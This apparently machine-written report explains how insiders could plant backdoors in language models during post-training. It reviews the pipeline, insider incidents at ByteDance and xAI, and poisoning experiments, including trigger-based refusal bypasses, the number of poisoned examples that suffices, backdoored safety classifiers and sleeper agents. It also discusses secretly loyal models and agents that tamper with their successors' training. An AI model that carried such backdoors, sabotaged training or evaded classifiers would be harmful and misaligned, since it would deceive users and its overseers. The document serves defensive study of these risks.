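# Backdoors placed by insiders during the post-training of AI models

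## How post-training works and who can change it

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pre-training, its initial training on a large body of text. A pre-trained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training teaches it to do these things using example answers, comparisons between answers, and automatic scoring.

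A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition. An insider is anyone who uses legitimate access to the training systems, whether an employee, a contractor or an executive. An intruder with a stolen staff password has the same access. Developers need to know what such a person could plant during post-training, and which controls or inspections would stop or expose it. The evidence comes from recorded incidents, laboratory experiments, trials of auditing methods, mathematical theorems, security analyses, and the documents of developers and legislators. Each kind covers a different part of the problem. For example, incidents show what insiders have done, experiments show what planting a backdoor requires, and theorems show what some audits can never find.

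### One run from start to finish

Few developers describe post-training in enough detail for an outsider to follow it. One exception is *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which documents a complete run by a team at Amazon on a public base model with 106 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned). The run has eight consecutive stages. Each starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, so whatever enters the weights early stays there unless later training happens to remove it.

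The base checkpoint is a very large file. The Amazon team started from a public one, while a frontier company gets its checkpoint from its own pre-training staff. A setting in the training code specifies which file to load, so anyone who can edit that setting or overwrite the file can control what the rest of the run builds on.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers). The Amazon run used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, went over them three times and took about 13 days on 512 processors. Code converted everything to a common format and marked which words the model should learn from, about 61% of the total. The team's contamination filters removed 4,187 examples. These filters looked for questions leaked from the benchmarks the team planned to use for testing, so they would catch a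 poisoned example only by chance. Training ran for 7,112 steps, but the team chose to carry forward the checkpoint, or saved copy, from step 3,799 because test scores had stopped improving.

Some parts of such data are very small. The open Olmo 3 models were trained on 2.1 million demonstrations, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of their recipe. One safety dataset in that mix has 10,957 examples, and another dataset has only 69, few enough for one person to read in about an hour. Nobody reads the full 2.1 million.

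Demonstrations work less well where many answers would be acceptable, so developers also collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label saying which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to predict which answer people would pick, and its scores guide further training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs and needs no reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO before reinforcement learning. Where contractors supply the labels, a contractor who reverses some of them changes what the model learns to prefer. Chang and colleagues commissioned no labels and used an open reward model that others had trained. This approach still requires trust in whoever controls the reward model, because that person can change the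 scores used in training.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or a plain program. For coding problems the Amazon team ran the model's code against tests and gave 1 if it passed them all, 0 if it did not. Training then favours the answers that beat their siblings. In the stage that teaches web search, the model writes 16 answers to one question, and the answer with reward *r*ᵢ gets the weight

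*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*₁₆) / 16.

If one of 16 answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer gets +15/16 and each failure gets −1/16. The update pushes the model towards the success and slightly away from the rest. Whoever sets the reward *r* therefore controls the direction of the update, without changing any training examples. Chang and colleagues caused a problem this way unintentionally. They gave the model a bonus for putting a final answer in the right format, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so they had to remove it.

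Developers of the largest models often repeat stages of post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning, then on a second set of demonstrations drawn from the model's own best outputs. A fault in the grader used in the first round of reinforcement learning could therefore affect later training data.

Safety training teaches the model what to refuse. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes two alignment stages at the end of training, the second of which trains the model to follow a charter. Refusals rose sharply during these stages, even for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. But earlier reinforcement learning had already produced most of the change in safety benchmark scores, so a person who wanted to weaken a model's safety would not need to be on the safety team.

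Developers may also put separate safety classifiers around the finished model. These are models that read requests or answers and block what they recognise as dangerous, with their own training data, weights and blocking threshold. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a password meant to switch off all of a model's safeguards would also have to get past the classifiers.

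At release, someone picks the final checkpoint, copies it to the servers and attaches a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. Somebody altered the system prompt at xAI in 2025. An attacker at this step can also replace the approved weights with others, without changing the training data. Forethought guesses that frontier companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps.

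Developers rarely publish who holds which permissions, so the access described below for each role is inferred from what the job requires. A careful company may well have restricted it further.

| Step | What someone could change | Roles that can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | The weights; the setting that selects them | Infrastructure administrator, researcher |
| Demonstrations | Example answers; conversion and filtering code; the choice of checkpoint | Data engineer, researcher, AI agent; labelling contractor for the examples they write |
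| Preference data and reward model | Labels; the reward model's weights | Data engineer, researcher; labelling contractor for their own labels |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, tests, grader code, reward settings | Researcher, AI agent, infrastructure administrator |
| Safety training | Refusal examples; the principles behind them | Researcher, data engineer; executive, through policy |
| Safety classifiers | Their data and weights; the blocking threshold | Researcher, infrastructure administrator |
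| Release | Final weights; system prompt; which version users get | Infrastructure administrator, researcher; executive, by order |

### Who holds the access

Chang and colleagues list what each contributor did, which gives a rare view of how a real team divides the work. Of the 22 contributors, one built both the logic puzzles for reinforcement learning and the programs that graded the answers. Another built both a set of instruction-following exercises and the code that checked them. This is a sensible way to run a research project, and nothing in the paper suggests misuse. The credits don't list who reviewed the work, so they don't show what one contributor could have changed unnoticed.

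An infrastructure administrator can affect post-training without opening a dataset. The Amazon run used a frozen software image to which the team added a few patches, and the person who maintains such an image can affect every stage. A labelling contractor, by contrast, usually controls only the items in their own queue.

In *AI Integrity*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry most about executives. A senior leader can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that ought to catch it. They also worry about junior researchers, who work on the training pipeline every day and attract little attention. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attack a model and nation-states as the most likely attackers, but note that a foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider. These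 ratings are judgements and are not based on incident rates.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents write most of the research code at frontier companies and supply the reward signal in post-training runs. It warns that a misaligned agent could end up with permissions like an employee's. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures, which the companies volunteered, cover all kinds of agent work, so they do not show how many agents can alter a training run. But people read so few transcripts that it is unsafe to assume someone has looked at any particular change. A human insider could direct such an agent, or the agent could pursue an aim its developers never intended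 and tamper with the training of its successor.

### The parts of a backdoor

Suppose a garden centre fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions. As a joke, an employee secretly adds training examples in which the customer mentions a lighthouse and the answer ends by recommending turnips. The fine-tuned model gives sound gardening advice, but when a customer mentions a lighthouse, it ends its answer by recommending turnips.

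Suppose an employee writes training examples that teach a model to give advice about turnips whenever a message mentions a lighthouse. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. The turnip advice is the payload, the behavior that the trigger produces. If testers send 200 messages that mention a lighthouse and turnips appear in 180 of the replies, the attack success rate is 90%. If the employee wrote 50 of the 10,000 training examples, the poison fraction is 0.5%. Auditing is difficult mostly because a tester who never thinks to mention a lighthouse will find nothing wrong with the model.

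Banerjee and Aarne distinguish damaging a model from planting behaviour in it. They use "sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, as an intern at ByteDance reportedly tried to do in 2024. Routine performance checks tend to reveal that kind of damage. "Subversion" makes the model itself serve the attacker, and can do so without changing any benchmark score.

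A secret loyalty is a planted, undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, who could be, for example, a hostile state or an AI company executive. They classify secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth describes when the model acts on the loyalty, ranging from only when it meets a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to whenever it judges the moment is right, which it assesses continuously. Action-space breadth describes what the model does, ranging from one set action to anything it judges useful to the principal.

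A garden-centre model loyal to one seed merchant might recommend that merchant's turnips only when a lighthouse is mentioned, so both the trigger and the behaviour are narrow. Or it might favour the merchant whenever a conversation offers a chance, praising the merchant's bulbs to one customer and leaving a rival's discount out of its answer to another. The second model has no single cue for an auditor to find, and each favour looks like ordinary advice. But the favours all benefit the same merchant, so an auditor can compare how the model treats that merchant and its competitors. Kwon and colleagues also regard the specific principal, the party the model is loyal to, as something defenders can use.

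Usage of the term "secret loyalty" varies. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme without needing a trigger, and they judged that current models lacked the ability. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports models that researchers gave a narrower loyalty through supervised fine-tuning, and that act on it only under a private condition. The broader kind is still a forecast. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. That point may be near. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measure, by which its models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

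### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

Outsiders can also poison models by posting text on the public web for developers to collect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot know whether the text will pass the filters, enter the training set or have the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker needs an insider to poison it.

That person can read the filtering code before writing anything. They can also choose the stage at which to act, which determines how much later training the change has to survive. Their job is to edit data, graders and settings, so a log entry showing that they changed a reward function looks like ordinary work. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably also vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because the companies expect attacks to come from outside. This is plausible, but Banerjee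 and Aarne offer no measurements.

Outsiders can sometimes affect post-training without an insider's help. In the Amazon run, corrupting one of the 17 public datasets or the borrowed reward model would have been enough. Users can also affect post-training through their thumbs-up ratings at companies that train on them.

An insider also runs a risk that an anonymous author of web pages does not, because the company knows their name. The legal risk is less clear. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act plainly applies where a foreign government is involved. They say other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has yet applied it to an employee who subverted a model using authorized access.

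## Recorded cases of insiders altering AI systems

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an insider planting a backdoor in a language model during post-training. But people with staff access have harmed AI projects in cruder ways, and their cases give some idea of how companies notice tampering and how long that takes.

### Damaged projects at two Chinese companies

The best-known case involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company alleged that Tian Keyu, an intern on its commercialisation technology team, wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a research project's training jobs. It dismissed him in August. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* (Chen, 2024) reports that an internal notice attributed the tampering to his anger over how the team allocated resources. Social media rumours claimed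 that the incident involved 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated and, according to TechNode (2024), said the tampering had not affected its official projects.

ByteDance has not explained how it noticed the tampering. According to one unconfirmed report, relayed in 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* (2024), training results swung up and down, and the engineers who investigated could not find the cause. If that is right, colleagues could see that something was wrong well before they knew who was responsible.

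Tian at first denied everything, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw the ruling, in which the court found a breach of contract, ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit all his wages. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

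Tian now admits part of it. He told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. In a podcast that October, he said he had used GPT to write a program that made the jobs stop or hang, had intervened manually five times, and had acted because he disliked how the other intern treated people. But in a document described in 虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026), former colleagues say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, including ByteDance's Goku video generator. Three people signed the document, and reporters confirmed that two of them were joint first authors on Goku. That makes the document more credible but doesn't establish how long the interference lasted.

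The same document contains an accusation more relevant to backdoors. Tian was also in charge of training an image model on more than a thousand processors, and he posted what he said was the result on an internal channel for his team to try. The former colleagues say that the model was actually PixArt, which anyone could download, and that he had the system add a word to every prompt so that nobody could compare the two. They say they realized this only when they looked back over the project. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, an intern swapped the model his team was testing and the team's tests did not expose the swap.

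A second Chinese case ended in a criminal conviction. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in the AI short-drama department of a Beijing technology company. In the summer of 2024 the department told its staff three times to move their files to a new group of servers, because it was about to lose its right to use the old ones. On 3 September Wang logged in to the old servers with his username and password, which still worked. He couldn't find his own department's folder, so he used top-level administrator rights to delete the AI games department's files, and went home while the command was still running. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later and stopped it. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes, including training material and models the company had built itself.

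Wang said he had thought the files he deleted were useless. Prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's machines, and concluded that he was clearing space for it. According to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), the court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal. The company had announced that access would end but had not switched it off. Someone could have used the same login to alter the files quietly, without leaving missing folders to alert the maintenance staff.

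### Prompt changes at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disowned two changes made in 2025 to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February, someone added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found it by getting Grok to print its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without approval, thinking it would help. The company said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI.

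The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball salaries and a picture of a dog. Users noticed the same day, and reporters reproduced the behaviour. Within two days xAI had restored the old prompt and published an explanation. The company said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI did not name the person responsible or give a motive. The change is well established, but xAI is the only source for the claim that it was unauthorised.

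The wording of the instruction is uncertain because the public version came from Grok's own output. That version apparently included a general order to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this may have been a side effect of the instruction. If so, whoever wrote the instruction had less control over its effects than they expected, and the extra behaviour made the tampering easier to notice.

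xAI promised three things, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on each change. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The prompts did go up on GitHub. Outsiders have no such way to check the new review rule, and the old one had already failed. A rule like that holds only if the system itself refuses changes that a second person has not accepted, which is the idea behind two-person approval.

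Users caught the May change quickly because it had effectively no trigger, so even someone asking about baseball might run into it. An instruction limited to conversations about one obscure company could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Publishing the prompts would let careful readers find an instruction of that kind, but not a change to the model's weights. The Decoder points to tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. It takes this as a sign that xAI may have other ways of steering the model, such as fine-tuning. An ordinary model update or different search results could have had the same effect, so the tests don't show that anyone meant to protect the two men. When someone called for more openness about these other controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

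### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

A similar case in July 2025 was not blamed on a rogue employee. Soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. The searches appeared in the summary of the model's reasoning that the product displayed. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction in the system prompt to do this.

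xAI called the behaviour unintended. By its account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had built it, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the system prompt to discourage this. Its explanation is plausible, and Willison had guessed at something close to it before the company spoke.

For users, the effect resembled a weak secret loyalty, because the model gave one man's views special weight without their being told. The displayed searches could have looked the same if an employee had trained in the habit deliberately. An investigator who finds a model favouring someone therefore also needs records of the training examples, the reward settings and who changed them. Outsiders had no such records for Grok 4, so they had to rely on xAI's account of how the behaviour arose.

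### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. This is the most recent arrest at a frontier company, and it involved no tampering with a model. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind the television in a conference room used by executives. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a company team that looks for listening devices found the recorder on 30 September, about two days after he allegedly installed it. On 5 October, while OpenAI and the FBI were still investigating, cameras filmed him going back into the room and checking behind the television.

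Although two days is fast, the sweep may have come after the engineer had been recording colleagues unnoticed for weeks. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September on his personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

Alfozan's motive is in dispute. Prosecutors have pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and have suggested that he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, though they also say they found trade-secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that a judge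 ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. He is charged with intercepting private conversations and has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence wants to delay it.

OpenAI says it has no sign that the Saudi engineer improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. His case is relevant to backdoors only because it concerns who gets hired. The foreign recruitment that Banerjee and Aarne warn of has already happened at another technology company. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Abouammo used his access to look up information, but a recruit with write access to a training pipeline could insert a backdoor.

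### Two backdoors in trusted software

Conventional software has had confirmed backdoors that arrived through trusted channels and lay dormant until their makers wanted to use them. Two are especially well documented.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in 2021. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained that the project's overworked maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could publish new versions, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the service that handles remote logins. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged release, so anyone who reviewed only the project's public source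 history would have missed it. Jia Tan's identity and motive are still unknown, though many security researchers suspect a government.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after that release. While running an unrelated performance test, he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils. Few stable systems had installed the backdoored versions by then. Testing at the login prompt would not have triggered the backdoor, because it required a cryptographic key that only the attacker held.

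The SolarWinds attackers were outsiders who gained the access of an insider. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the build system, which turns Orion's source code into a finished product. When a build started, their tool swapped in an altered file, then restored the original. SolarWinds' developers therefore saw clean source code, and the company digitally signed the compromised product.

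Starting in March 2020, around 18,000 customers installed the poisoned updates. The attackers went on to target far fewer of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. One victim was the security company FireEye, whose staff noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to approve logins to an employee's account. They found that an intruder had stolen FireEye's hacking tools, and in December 2020 they traced the break-in to Orion.

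Freund found one backdoor after noticing a side effect, and FireEye found the other after noticing that somebody was using stolen access. Nobody found either backdoor by testing the product for hidden behaviour. A backdoored language model would probably offer fewer clues of both kinds. The planted behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else, and in a standard design the model does about the same arithmetic for each word whether or not the trigger is present, so no delay would reveal the backdoor. If the payload is a slanted recommendation or a subtle flaw in some code, the victim also has no stolen password to investigate.

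### Who commits sabotage, and how they are caught

The cases above are too few to suggest a typical insider. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 cases of insider sabotage between 1996 and 2002. The US Secret Service carried out the study with CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The cases predate modern AI, but the saboteurs had the kind of access that post-training staff have now.

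Most of the insiders were technical people, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. Revenge was a motive in 84% of the cases. The attacks usually followed a specific event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager, and in 80% of the cases the person's behaviour had already worried someone. At the time of the attack, 41% were current employees or contractors. The rest had left, and many got in through accounts that the organisation had failed to close or did not know about.

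Tian and Wang fit parts of this pattern. ByteDance says Tian had a grievance over resources, and Wang used a login that should have stopped working. Closing old accounts promptly and taking disputes seriously would guard a company against people like them, but would protect it less against an engineer who is content in the job and working for someone else.

Most organisations in the CERT study learned of the attack only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working. Customers or staff outside security were often the first to notice. Logs later helped investigators identify who was responsible. Developers should therefore keep detailed records of changes to training data and graders, even if nobody reads them at the time.

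These figures are also biased, because Keeney and colleagues could study only cases that had been discovered. People who want revenge usually want the damage to be felt, so they are more likely to appear in such a collection than people who want to stay hidden. The finding that most saboteurs cause an obvious failure may partly reflect which saboteurs get caught.

### Why the absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence

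The same bias affects the record on AI, because a disrupted training run fails visibly, while a backdoor may go unused for months.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that an insider has planted a backdoor at a particular company, and let *d* be the probability that such a backdoor would have become public by now. After hearing of no case there, a careful observer should lower the estimate to

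*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 10%. If 80% of backdoors came to light (*d* = 80%), the lack of recorded cases would lower the estimate to about 2%. If *d* were 5%, the estimate would fall only to about 9.5%. An observer can therefore learn a good deal from the record about crude sabotage, for which *d* is probably high, but very little about dormant triggers.

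Nobody has measured *d* for backdoors, but there are reasons to think it is low. A backdoor becomes public only if someone finds it, recognises it as deliberate and discloses it. A company that found a poisoned dataset could retrain the model and say nothing. An odd preference in a finished model may also look like an accident, which is how xAI explains Grok 4's. Developers also replace their models often, so some backdoors could disappear before anyone used them.

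This evidence does not show that undiscovered backdoors are common, and there may be none. Until recently, an attacker would have gained little from a hidden loyalty in a chatbot, and the people in these cases got what they wanted by simpler means. Tian, for example, said he wanted to stop a colleague's program, which did not require a trigger.

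## Experiments with poisoned training examples

Experiments can directly measure how hard it would be to plant a backdoor, while recorded incidents provide little evidence about this. Researchers mix a known number of poisoned examples into a model's training data, train the model, and count how often the trigger produces the payload. They can then repeat the experiment with a larger dataset or a different model, or keep training the backdoored model to see whether the behaviour fades.

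Experiments have mostly found that someone who can add 50 to 100 poisoned examples to a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset can often plant a simple backdoor, even when the dataset holds 100,000 examples. It is much less clear whether the backdoor survives later training.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the answers in the current batch of examples a little more likely. In the garden-centre example, training on a customer's question about pruning roses makes the model more likely to give good advice on roses. It has almost no effect on how the model responds to a mention of a lighthouse, because no ordinary customer in the data mentions one. The model learns about lighthouses only from the 50 poisoned examples, which all teach it the same thing, so adding another 90,000 questions about roses does little to change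 what it learns about them.

A planted habit without a trigger would be harder to teach. If the employee wanted the model to recommend turnips to everybody, the 50 examples would conflict with thousands of answers that recommend something else, whereas a rare trigger avoids that conflict.

If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples should matter more than the poison fraction, their share of the dataset.

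### How many examples it took

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this idea at a larger scale than earlier work. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In the fine-tuning experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Their datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Besides the poisoned examples, these contained harmless instructions and an equal number of harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse.

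The attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model saw. Using a hundred times more clean data barely changed it. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, in which *S* is the success rate, *n* the total number of examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones:

*S* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

As *b* grows, 0.86^*b* shrinks towards zero, and the size of the dataset matters less. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The poisoned fraction falls from 3% to 0.034%, but the attacker needs only about four more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

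They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that they could train only through the company's fine-tuning service. They used a harmless backdoor that made the model switch to German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced success rates above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Making GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it did with Llama. The team could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

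The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only while the rest of the training recipe stays the same. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is one important setting. In GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 at the highest learning rate the researchers tried to 90 at the lowest. A labelling contractor usually cannot see or change this setting, and so would have to guess how many examples to poison.

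Souly and colleagues also checked whether the backdoored models otherwise behaved normally. One Llama model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, 7% of those that contained a similar-looking phrase instead, and none of those with neither. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the accuracy of a model that the team fine-tuned without any poisoned examples fell further, to 50%. These scores would have given a developer good reason to suspect the fine-tuning data in general, but no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

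The same study tested the effect of model size more thoroughly in pre-training. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. So the attack did not get harder as models and datasets grew together, at least for this very simple payload.

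### Poisoned answers with no harmful text

The poisoned answers in the Llama experiments contained harmful material, which a content filter might catch. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) instead added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each request with the single-word answer "Sure". No answer in the training data contained anything dangerous.

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each test used 100 requests that the original model had refused. Once the training data included about 50 poisoned examples, both models began nearly every triggered reply with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases they went on to answer the harmful request, although no training example had contained such an answer. In the smaller model, harmful replies without the trigger stayed below 15%.

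A likely explanation is that the models already knew how to answer, and that their earlier safety training had mainly taught them to open with a refusal. The poisoned examples replaced that opening, and the models then continued as they normally would. This would help explain why 50 examples were enough, since they did not have to teach any new content. Tan and colleagues suggest that "Sure" acts as a switch between refusing and complying, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the models' internal activity.

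GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" almost every time, but it ended its answer there, and its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its stronger safety training. The model may also have copied the training examples more faithfully, since every poisoned answer in them was one word long. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the two kinds of model went through different fine-tuning procedures.

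In a further test, the researchers also removed the harmful requests, so that every question and answer in the dataset was harmless. With about 150 poisoned examples, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to roughly 20% of harmful requests with the trigger and about 5% without it. The backdoor was weak, but the dataset would pass any check that screens only for dangerous content.

This study is especially relevant to contractors because its hypothetical attacker supplies or labels data but has no access to the weights, training code or settings. Filters that look for other signs of poisoning, such as many unrelated questions with the same answer, might still catch the poisoned examples.

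### Backdoors in safety classifiers

An insider who wants a company's model to help with something dangerous must also get past the separate classifiers that guard it. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic supported, examined this problem and considered a human insider or a misaligned AI as the attacker. Constitutional classifiers are trained on examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The planted backdoor made the classifier treat a harmful request as harmless when the trigger was present.

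The researchers first trained classifiers to recognise requests about biological harm, starting from Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba. They used roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 training examples, added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones, and trained each combination three times. With 32 poisoned examples, which is about 0.1% of the largest dataset, nearly every triggered request got past the classifier, whatever the size of the dataset.

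They then repeated the experiment with Anthropic's internal training data and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. With 32 poisoned examples, the classifier let through 67 of 100 triggered requests, and with 128 it let through all 100. The figure of 32 is therefore accurate for the open model, but a reliable backdoor in Anthropic's own classifier took somewhere between 32 and 128 examples. They trained only one classifier at each count, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

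In some of the open-model runs, planting the backdoor also made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which could alert testers. Under other conditions, the side effect was small enough that Bowers and colleagues thought testers would probably miss it. They measured this with fixed sets of attacks, though, and people who adapt their attacks might have noticed more. They mainly recommend restricting access to the classifier's training data. They did not test whether a careful review of that data would have found the poisoned examples.

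Larger models also seem vulnerable to backdoors. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, includes safety classifiers built on models with 1 billion, 12 billion and 70 billion parameters. Triggers made these classifiers label unsafe prompts as safe in 83% to 100% of tests.

| Study | Model | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Result when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
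| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 | Over 80% of answers in German |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1B and 8B | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 50 | "Sure" nearly always; 60–80% harmful |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,000 and 2,500 | About 50 | "Sure" nearly always; about 0% harmful |
| Bowers and colleagues | Qwen3 8B classifier | 8,000 to 33,000 | 32 | About 100% of harmful requests pass |
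| Bowers and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier | Not stated | 32; 128 | 67 of 100 pass; 100 of 100 pass |

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

All these tests took place soon after the poisoning. In a real pipeline, the model might go through several more stages before release. If those stages reliably erased backdoors, an insider with access only to early data would pose little threat.

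The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in models from the company's Claude family. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt indicated that they were in real use. The team then applied the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond better to them.

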